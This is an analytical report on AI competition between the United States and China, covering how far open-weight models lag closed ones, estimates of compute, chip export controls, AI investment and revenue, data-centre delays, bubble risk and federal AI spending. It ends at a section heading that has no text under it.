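A gap measured in days is easier to interpret than one measured in points. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score and finds the day a publicly available closed model first matched it. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November.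 It grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so the reported gap depends partly on when it is measured.

Earlier Chinese models were further behind when their weights were released. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. These figures suggest that the lag has shortened, but Epoch AI's general index of capabilities puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla promotes open software, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the lag.

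In cybersecurity the gap appears wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, estimated the gap by comparing Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with the best closed models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a gap of four to seven months using GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Both estimates predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so they may already be somewhat out of date.

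All of these comparisons are between open and closed models. They approximate a comparison between China and the United States only because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. A Chinese company may have a stronger model whose weights it has not released.

Unreleased models distort the figures more. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 but gave it only to trusted cyber defenders, so a comparison of public models would have missed the strongest American system for finding and exploiting software flaws. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Chinese companies can hold models back too. American companies probably have more unreleased work, since they have far more chips for experiments,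 but outsiders can't check this.

Developers can also tune a model to a particular test by training it on similar questions, which raises its score more than its ability. This is easiest when the questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests, and open models were roughly eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions and four to six months behind on the nine with public ones. Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because the private tests may also have measured different skills. But a government judging how close its rivals are should still trust private tests more, and these suggest a longer American lead than most headlines do.

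### Why counts of compute disagree

Epoch AI put almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI cluster capacity in the United States in May 2025. China had roughly 15%, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, has credited China with 39% of the world's "intelligent" computing power and the United States with 31%. In an earlier paper, CAICT put China at 52% and the United States at 19%, The Hindu reported.

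The two organisations counted different things. Epoch AI listed the large clusters of advanced chips it could identify, which are a minority of the world total, and missed small or secret ones. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) based its total on shipments, including 500,000 AI servers over six years. An underused data centre that a Chinese city equipped with slow chips in 2019 would add to CAICT's total but would be of little use for training a frontier system.

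China reports compute in EFLOPS, or billions of billions of calculations a second, but these totals are also hard to compare because chips calculate much faster with short, imprecise numbers than with long ones. An H100 is about fifteen times as fast at 16-bit precision, which suits AI, as at the 32-bit precision common in older scientific computing. China's industry ministry reported 90 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2024, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). By June 2025 the official figure was 788 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision, almost nine times as much. The Henan government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) projected growth of about 40% for the whole year. The jump is much more likely to reflect a change of unit than construction on that scale.

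Measured at 16-bit precision, China's official figure of 788 EFLOPS fits the lower estimates of its share of the world's AI computing capacity. An H100 chip does about a thousandth of an EFLOPS at that precision, so China's total equals roughly 800,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which would give China around 4%. The dates differ by six months and the official count may omit some capacity, but no plausible correction would raise 4% to 39%. China's own data chief, Liu Liehong, ranked the country second in the world in August 2025, according to China Daily's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025).

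Newer counts also depend on whether they measure the chips Chinese companies own or the chips they can use. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* describes that share as falling. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

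Chinese companies can use more chips than they own because they also rent some abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total, including rented and smuggled chips, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, an eighth of the world's total, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese AI services need, is almost the same, though its author warns that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Rented compute is the least certain part. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, which is wide because cloud companies don't publish the figure.

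Five American companies own about fourteen times as much compute as all of China, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. Following takes fewer resources than leading because a follower can read published research, train on a leading model's answers and avoid approaches that have already failed. The chip advantage should be more visible in how many customers a country can serve and how many AI agents it can run at once, which model scores don't measure.

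### Chip export controls, looser and then tighter

The United States imposed chip controls in 2022 and 2023 to keep China's share of compute low. In November 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes the rules, began requiring a licence for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for chip sales worldwide. After industry and allies protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

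Washington's most important concession to China concerned the H200, a chip much more powerful than the H20, which it had banned and then allowed again earlier in 2025. On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could ship H200s to approved customers in China. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse almost every application, with case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the chips must pass through the United States for laboratory tests, and the government collects a 25% tariff on them there. BIS (2026) justified loosening the controls by the need to maintain American technological superiority, the same reason usually given for tightening them.

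Chips also reached Chinese companies by other routes. Some dealers smuggled them. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, some of whose chips may have gone to China. Other chips went to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, because the May 2025 announcement had left sellers unsure which rules BIS still enforced. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* describes a report that Chinese-owned subsidiaries had bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips this way. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that such sales had required a licence since 2023, as Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* explains.

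Renting access to chips abroad was legal. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces this to a 2009 official opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. A Chinese developer barred from importing a chip into Shanghai could therefore train a model on the same kind of chip in Malaysia.

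Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and addresses rented access, rerouting and foreign manufacture together. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing significant compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for significant compute is 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, while a frontier project needs tens of thousands. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting one customer's compute across several sites.

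The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the Commerce Secretary considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The rule also requires foreign chip plants and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip, and it leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise. Without such a limit, a Chinese company could have had its own designs made abroad instead of buying Nvidia's chips.

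The rule will be hard to enforce because it depends on what sellers know about their customers. A Chinese company could rent through an intermediary that hides its ownership. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat should work on operators who want Nvidia's next chips, but not on those who already have all the chips they need. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's claims about past arrangements could be challenged legally. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the rule appeared.

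### Whether the controls preserve the lead

The strongest evidence for the controls is Huawei's low output. A September 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's production of AI compute this year at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Without foreign memory, the share could fall to around 1% by 2028. Huawei plans much better chips, but better designs won't help if it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia's output is also growing. Tao cites a forecast by the research company IDC that China's computing capacity will reach 2,782 EFLOPS in 2028, equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, or a seventh of the world's 2025 capacity.

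The U.S. lead on Arena shrank from an 85% win rate to 56% while the chip controls were in force, so the controls clearly didn't stop Chinese developers from catching up. Critics can cite this, but it is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with free access to chips. Chinese companies also trained during those years on chips they had bought before the bans, weaker chips that Nvidia made for them, and smuggled and rented chips, so their progress only shows what happened under controls with large gaps. The November rule will be a better test if the government enforces it.

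The other criticism is that controls give China a reason to replace American chips, and the crash chipmaking programme that Chan described to Congress supports this criticism. But Beijing has limited H200 imports, which suggests that Chinese developers wouldn't stay dependent on American technology even if the United States allowed more chip sales, as Nvidia would like. China would probably pursue substitutes whatever Washington did. Looser controls might slow that effort by a few years, but they would give Chinese developers more compute now.

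The export controls have probably both preserved the American lead in compute and sped up the development of Chinese substitutes. Until about 2028, the effect on the American lead looks much larger, because Chinese production is starting from such a low base. After that, which effect is larger depends mostly on whether China learns to make its own advanced memory and lithography machines. If it does, the United States will have lost a large market and most of its leverage, and Chinese companies may also sell chips to other countries.

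### Researchers

Export controls can't stop people from moving, and fewer AI scholars are moving to the United States. Arrivals have fallen 89% since 2017, with a steep drop in the past year, according to AI Index figures that Rogelberg reports. The country still has more AI researchers than any other, and more still arrive than leave. Most of those who came earlier are still at work, so the fall in arrivals matters more for the 2030s than for the present.

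China also depends less on American training than it once did. Rogelberg describes a Hoover Institution study of the researchers behind DeepSeek's five main papers. Nearly all of them had studied or trained in China. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. One company's staff may not be typical, but DeepSeek is among China's best developers.

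## What American commercial leadership consists of

A country leads commercially in AI when its companies are ahead on most of four measures: the infrastructure they own, the capital they raise, the revenue they earn and the customers who depend on their products. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, but that covers only the first measure.

Good models don't guarantee commercial leadership. Z.ai in Beijing makes one of the strongest open-weight models, but its sales were running at about $53 million a year, compared with $25 billion for OpenAI, according to the latest figures in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Microsoft, by contrast, sells AI on a huge scale without making a top-ranked model.

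A company's success also doesn't automatically give its government power. The US government can stop Nvidia from selling chips to China, but it doesn't own the data centres or choose their customers. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists its legal fight with the Pentagon among the risks to its business.

### Capital and infrastructure

Private AI investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times the Chinese figure of $12.4 billion. Stanford HAI's figures cover venture capital, private equity and similar financing for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. They leave out Chinese state funds, so the ratio overstates the American advantage in total funding. The ratio also depends on a few very large deals. One $40 billion OpenAI round, led by SoftBank of Japan, equals about a seventh of the American total.

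Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 falls outside this measure because the company sold the shares to the public. It priced them at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Private investors had valued it at $965 billion earlier in the year, according to Ortutay and Condon's *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public* (2026). Anthropic raised about $81 billion, and the rest of the valuation is for shares that others already held.

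News reports called Anthropic's offering the largest ever, although Ortutay and Condon put SpaceX's June offering at $86 billion. The totals for the two offerings may treat extra shares differently. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that Anthropic's shares stood about 45% above the offer price by 4 December. The rise added roughly $675 billion to the company's value in 15 days, too short a time for the business to have changed much.

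Capital spending by established companies is larger still. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...*. The total of up to $740 billion is well above the $650 billion they planned in the spring. By comparison, China's Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan, or about €15 billion, in the year to March 2026, according to BOFIT.

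These totals are an inexact measure of AI infrastructure in the United States, because Amazon's capital spending also covers warehouses and Microsoft has pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India. The number of data centres is less informative, because a small server hall counts the same as a frontier campus. MeriTalk (2026) reports 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

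Private investment in AI and capital spending on it overlap, so adding the two American figures for 2025, which gives some $700 billion, counts some money twice. If a start-up raises $10 billion and builds a data centre with it, the same dollars appear in both figures. The overlap is less direct when a start-up rents its compute. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025 and Anthropic about $7 billion, mostly on rented capacity, and that rent helps pay for the cloud companies' buildings. Some cloud companies also invest in the start-ups that rent from them, so Amazon can put money into Anthropic and get part of it back as rent. Nobody publishes the size of the overlap, so it is safer to report the two figures separately.

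### Revenue and dependent customers

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 13.5 times as much as a year earlier. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that investors can convert into shares had become more valuable. The business itself had an operating loss of $693 million, and day-to-day operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

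OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. This was roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. OpenAI calculates the figure by projecting recent subscriptions and usage over a year, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's half-year figure, which counts revenue already earned. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the latest quarter.

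Customers depend on a product when leaving it would be expensive. In June the research company PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic had more than 1,000 customers paying over $1 million a year and that existing customers were increasing their spending by at least 40% annually. This growth suggests that customers find the product useful, but a company can often switch its software to another model fairly quickly. OpenAI's revenue flattened after one new model disappointed customers, so its customers' dependence on it seems limited.

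Companies probably depend more on their cloud provider than on their AI model developer, because moving data and software takes longer than switching models. AI developers also depend on the cloud companies. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. American commercial leadership therefore rests more securely on the cloud companies than on any one model developer.

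### What a year's delay costs

American companies can stay ahead in infrastructure only if they can keep building. *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, June 2026), estimates what the same 100-megawatt AI data centre would be worth in each of ten countries. A site that size is large, but the biggest are ten times as large.

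The financial model includes the costs of construction, chips, electricity, maintenance and staff, as well as taxes and the time each country needs to get a site running. It assumes the owner rents out Nvidia GB200 chips at an initial $10 an hour, keeps them busy 70% of the time and replaces them every four years. The model adds up twelve years of cash flow and a final value of eight times average annual earnings. It discounts future money by about 6% a year, because a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar today. The resulting value of the American site is about $10 billion.

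| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, partly passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that companies should be willing to pay double the American price of electricity to open a data center a year sooner. Discounting explains most of this result. At a 6% discount rate, a $10 billion project is worth about $9.43 billion if everything happens a year later, a loss of around $570 million. The finding therefore depends on the assumed project value and discount rate. The consultancy CRA (2025) had calculated that companies would pay only about 25% more for energy, but it assumed a capital cost of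 $12 million per megawatt. That is low for a data center full of new Nvidia chips, and a lower capital cost makes idle time less expensive.

The model ranks the United Arab Emirates first and the United States second. An extra year's delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India, while finishing nine months faster would put it first. The ranking changes easily because the countries are close together, with the Emirates only 3.5% ahead. It also leaves out the war with Iran, which would move the Emirates to sixth if prolonged.

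The timelines are the model's weakest input. For the United States, the authors averaged the timelines of satellite-tracked projects, then raised the results to 18 months for sites with their own power and 30 for those on the grid. For India's grid, they relied heavily on two projects by one company. They also assume equal revenue everywhere, though a 5% rise in revenue would add 8.5% to a site's value, more than moving it from the United States to any other country in the ranking would. China isn't among the ten countries, so the model can't show whether American delays would help the main rival.

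### Grid limits and local opposition

The electricity grid is the most common cause of data center delays. New American power sources took an average of five years to connect to the grid in 2023, compared with less than two in the early 2000s. Texas takes two to three years because it connects power plants before it finishes upgrading the lines, and cuts their output when the lines are overloaded. Large transformers, which change the voltage, take more than two years to arrive and sometimes five. Imports met 71% of American demand for them in 2023, and new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment could make the shortage worse, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*.

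Developers of about 30% of planned American data centres expect to generate power on site, often with gas turbines, although turbines can be scarce too. The queue for grid power also overstates demand. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, citing people in the industry, report that two-thirds of data centres' requests for power disappear when developers have to pay a fee.

Public opposition to AI data centres is also growing. AGSI cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building them in their area. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, local opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months of 2026. Nearly 70% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans were opposed, so neither party can easily ignore the issue. People worry about electricity bills, the environment and jobs.

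Carnegie's 24-month estimate for the United States doesn't fully account for delays from local opposition, because it starts counting after a project has its main permits. A year-long zoning fight would add to the 24 months and could cause the same loss as a year's wait for power. But polls don't show how many projects local opposition has stopped. Developers usually seek permits in several places at once, and a company that one county turns away can build in another. So far, local opposition may have pushed data centres towards Texas and similar states more than out of the country.

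### American companies that use Chinese models

Some American companies have chosen Chinese open-weight models over American ones. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published an investigation of three of them: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies like these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 customer and host interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

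Alibaba gains little money from this, since neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer. The American companies that supply the computers still get paid. OpenAI, Anthropic and other American developers lose the sale and have to keep their prices low to win the next one. Chinese models therefore threaten American developers' revenue much more than American infrastructure.

The chairmen expect real dependence to develop later. They compare the models to Huawei network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model can be harder to trace than a radio mast because developers can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Some new Chinese licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access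 to its best models.

The comparison with Huawei is weaker on how hard it is to switch suppliers. The chairmen themselves write that replacing a model can take months of work, which is expensive but much easier than rebuilding a phone network. China also can't switch off a copy that Airbnb already has. It can withhold the next version, which matters more because models age quickly.

Three companies are too few to show how common the use of Chinese models is, and the committees say much of it is hard to track. The chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and building an American open-weight alternative (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Amazon released Ergo eleven days later. Building the alternative is the more important recommendation, because a ban without a good substitute would mostly raise costs for American companies.

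### Whether the boom could end in a crash

Companies could also lose the money they are spending. *The AI investment race*, a working paper published in July 2026 by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, compares the AI boom with the canal and railway manias of the nineteenth century and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. In its model, companies compete for a few dominant positions. Each company improves its own chances partly by reducing everyone else's, and ignores that harm when deciding how much to spend. Together they invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, or three times as much if lower prices attract few new customers. If the 1.5 figure applied to the four companies' plans for 2026, a third of their spending, or nearly $250 billion, would be excess.

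Debt makes a boom like this more dangerous because, if revenue disappoints, borrowers have to sell specialised chips at the same time and prices collapse. Circular financing, in which a supplier invests in its customer, can spread the damage, because the supplier loses both a buyer and an investment if the customer fails. The paper gives its authors' views, but the bank's annual report in June also compared AI with earlier booms that ended in falling investment (Fortune, 2026).

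OpenAI is the clearest example of the risk. It has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years starting in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's current revenue. Oracle has relied mainly on debt to build its data centres. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, according to Landymore. Richer companies are under strain too. The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in.

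The best evidence against a crash is that customers are paying. Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its costs, and it made a profit of $1.6 billion in the first half of the year, excluding share-based pay and donated shares. Most of the largest builders have also funded their building mainly from profits, which many dotcom companies didn't have. In January, BIS economists wrote in *Financing the AI boom* (2026) that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate", provided that AI companies met high expectations for earnings. In July, Weidensteiner and Balz of the German bank Commerzbank wrote in *The AI boom and its risks* (2026) that they expected the boom to continue for the time being.

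The working paper may also overstate the waste, because it assumes that a few winners will take most of the market. Three American developers now share the top of the rankings, and if that lasts, companies will have less reason to overspend to eliminate one another. But they will also have less power to raise prices, and they need revenue to grow enormously. In 2026, Amazon alone plans to spend, on average, more than five times as much per month as Anthropic earned per month in the first half of the year.

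It therefore seems quite possible that share prices will fall and some heavily indebted companies will fail, even if demand for AI keeps growing. That wouldn't necessarily end American commercial leadership. Many internet companies failed after 2000, but Amazon survived and American companies went on to dominate the industry. The data centres and power connections would also remain, and new owners could buy them cheaply. But AI chips may need replacing after about four years, whereas railway tracks from the 1840s stayed useful for decades. If investors stayed away for more than four years or so, the United States could lose much of its advantage in compute.

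## How much the US government invests in AI, and why the counts differ

Published totals of US federal AI spending range from about $3 billion to more than $90 billion because they cover different kinds of money over different periods. If private investors stayed away from AI for several years, the government would have to multiply its spending to replace them, and how many times over depends on which total is used.

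### What counts as public investment

Public investment in AI is government money for grants, contracts, loans, share purchases or state-owned facilities. A grant to a university laboratory that studies machine learning qualifies, but it is less clear whether buying AI products does. If the Pentagon buys chatbot subscriptions for its office staff, it is an ordinary customer, though the revenue helps the developer pay for its next model. A rise in federal "AI investment" may therefore only mean that agencies are using more AI software.

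Chip factories make a bigger difference to the total. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the government promised TSMC up to $6.6 billion for its plants in Arizona. Those plants make chips for phones as well as for AI, and the usual counts of AI spending exclude the money. Adding that one award to federal AI spending in 2024 would more than double it.

The size of a loan overstates what the public contributes. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity. Constellation has to repay the loan, so taxpayers bear only the cost of the discounted interest rate and the risk of default.

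Since 2025 companies have again been able to deduct the full cost of new computers from their taxable profit in the year they buy them. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a company that buys $10 billion of chips saves $2.1 billion that year, compared with $420 million under the ordinary schedule. It has nothing left to deduct in later years, so the early deduction is in effect an interest-free loan from the government. This is worth a lot to the companies building data centres, but a trucking firm gets the same deduction on its lorries, so it would be odd to count the whole policy as an investment in AI.

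The government can also offer land. Stanford HAI describes a January 2025 executive order that directed three departments to lease federal sites to companies for AI data centres. Trump replaced the order that July but kept the idea of offering federal land. Companies would pay rent, so the main benefit to them is getting a site sooner.

Government-owned computers are public investment, but splitting their cost between AI and other work takes guesswork. In November 2025 the Energy Department had the three fastest supercomputers on the standard world ranking, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). AI companies rarely enter their clusters in that ranking. The fastest of the three, El Capitan, mainly simulates nuclear weapons.

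The official estimates are in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report from the programme that coordinates federal computing research. Agencies put about $1.9 billion into high-capability computing infrastructure and applications in fiscal 2025 and classed $230 million of it as AI research. Counting the full $1.9 billion would raise the official total for AI research by about 40%.

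### Grants, research budgets and contract ceilings

Three recent counts come from Stanford HAI, CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* and a Brookings Institution study, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026).

| Count | What it covers | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | AI-related grants, contracts and other agreements | 2013–2024 | $20.4 billion, including $5.9 billion in 2024 |
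| CSIS | Non-defence AI research | Fiscal 2025 | About $3.3 billion |
| Denford and colleagues | Contracts that mention AI | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion obligated, with ceilings of $91.8 billion |

Stanford HAI used federal award records to count obligations, or money the government has legally committed. It counted each award only from when AI-related work appeared in it, which excludes earlier spending on projects that added AI later. Grants made up 86% of the 2024 total, and most came from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the health department. The rest was contracts and "other transaction agreements", which let agencies buy research and prototypes without following the ordinary purchasing rules. Most of the grants are small, with a median over the twelve years of $304,000, enough to buy about nine H100 chips at their release price.

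CSIS's figure matches the $3,316 million that the Biden administration requested for AI research in fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025. NITRD calls this total "nondefense", but its agency tables include about $676 million for the armed services and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. NITRD has since estimated that agencies actually had $4.2 billion for AI research that year. Without the Pentagon, that comes to about $3.3 billion, so CSIS's figure is about right, though apparently by coincidence.

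The official figures also depend on judgement. Agencies report their spending on projects that are mainly about AI, which came to $2.4 billion in 2025. They then estimate how much of their other research spending is relevant to AI, which added $1.8 billion. If a hospital uses a federal grant to test software that reads cancer scans, someone has to decide how much of the grant counts as AI spending.

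Stanford HAI's count is higher, and the NSF accounts for much of the difference. Stanford's percentages imply that the NSF gave about $1.9 billion in AI-related grants in 2024, while the official figure for its AI research is $825 million. Stanford probably counts whole grants, while the NSF counts only the part that concerns AI. A grant can also commit several years of money at once.

Denford and colleagues searched federal contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI". This method misses contracts that say only "machine learning" and includes the full value of contracts in which AI is a minor feature. They found 1,743 contracts worth $7.2 billion, or about $2.9 billion a year, whereas Stanford HAI found only $810 million in contracts and other agreements for 2024. Spending has grown since then, but Denford's looser search probably explains part of the gap.

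The $91.8 billion is a ceiling, the most the contracts could ever pay, and the government had obligated less than 8% of it. Most of the ceiling is in contracts that let an agency place separate orders and settle the price each time. In 2025, for example, the Army signed an agreement with the software company Palantir for up to $10 billion of orders over ten years, but it did not have to buy that much. The Pentagon accounts for 98.9% of the ceiling. The total is therefore mostly a measure of how much AI work the armed forces can easily order, rather than a budget.

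The reported growth also needs adjusting for the length of the periods studied. Denford and colleagues found that obligations were 966% higher than in their previous study, but the new study covers about 30 months and the old one about 20. Obligations per month rose roughly sevenfold.

Stanford HAI's $5.9 billion is the best of these estimates of total federal AI spending in a single year. The official $4.2 billion is a better estimate for research alone, because it comes from the agencies that spend the money and includes military research.

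### Public and private money in the same year

Stanford HAI compares its $20.4 billion count of public spending with the $285.9 billion that private investors put into American AI companies in 2025. The resulting ratio of 14 to 1 sets twelve years of public spending against one year of private investment, and the twelve years don't include 2025.

In 2024, private investment was about $109 billion and federal spending $5.9 billion, a ratio of more than 18 to 1. The twelve-year comparison therefore understates how far federal spending trailed private investment that year. If federal spending stayed level in 2025, growth in private investment raised the ratio to nearly 50 to 1.

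The private and public figures measure different things, even for the same year. Private investment pays for advertising, salaries and chips as well as research, while most of the public money is for research. The private figure also excludes established companies' capital spending. In 2025, that spending at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone was about a hundred times the official estimate of federal spending on AI research.

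People who want a much larger public effort often compare AI with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Each programme cost about 0.4% of national output in its most expensive year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Dividing each programme's total cost by national output over the years it ran gives an average of roughly 0.2%. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) gives the peak share, 0.4%, as the annual cost of each programme.

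American output was about $29 trillion in 2024. Federal AI spending was 0.02% of that, a twentieth of Apollo's peak share, and private AI investment was almost 0.4%. In 2025 private investment passed 0.9% of output, more than twice the peak share of either government programme. Private investors are paying for nearly all of the American AI effort.

In dollars, the Manhattan Project cost about as much per year as the federal government spent on AI in 2024. It averaged $4 billion a year in 2008 prices, or roughly $6 billion today. That was a far heavier burden in the 1940s, when the American economy was much smaller. The project also spent its money on a single goal, while most of Stanford HAI's count consists of more than twenty thousand separate grants.

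The Congressional Research Service wrote its comparison to judge energy research, but its test of who the customer is also applies to AI. The government was the only customer for the atomic bomb and the Moon rocket, so it could decide when they were good enough. New energy technology had to sell in a market, and the large demonstration projects of the 1970s and 1980s did badly partly because oil prices fell. Most AI also has to sell in a market, so a government that spent 0.4% of economic output on it could end up paying for systems that customers don't want.

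### The Commission's $32 billion target

In 2021, *Accelerating AI Innovation*, a chapter of the National Security Commission on AI's final report, called on the government to double non-defence AI research spending every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. That spending was just under $1 billion in 2020 and has grown much more slowly than the commission recommended.

The Commission worried that a few companies in a few cities were deciding the direction of research and concentrating on machine learning. It cited a study that counted 131 AI professors who left universities for companies between 2004 and 2018. It argued that most universities and start-ups could no longer afford the compute for advanced work, so it wanted the government to provide shared computers and data.

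Spending has more than tripled since 2020 but remains far below the target of $32 billion in fiscal 2026. The plan implied $16 billion in fiscal 2025, and agencies spent about a fifth of that. For 2026, the Trump administration requested about $2.2 billion outside the Pentagon. Even if agencies matched their 2025 spending, they would reach only about a tenth of the target.

The shortfall is a poor measure of how much useful research the country missed. The Commission chose $32 billion because it was close to federal spending on biomedical research, not because it had worked out how much AI researchers could use. The NSF's director gave better evidence in 2021, when he told Congress that the foundation was funding only half of what it could. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) explains that he meant the foundation was turning down as many good proposals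 as it accepted. By that account, American scientists could have used twice the money well. It is much less clear that AI researchers could have used 32 times as much within six years.

The Commission also predicted that a "passive national approach" relying too heavily on companies would not win the competition with China. The United States took roughly that approach, and its companies still make the highest-ranked models. But the Commission was right that AI development would become more concentrated, since only a few companies can now afford to train a frontier system.

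### Whether companies still need public research

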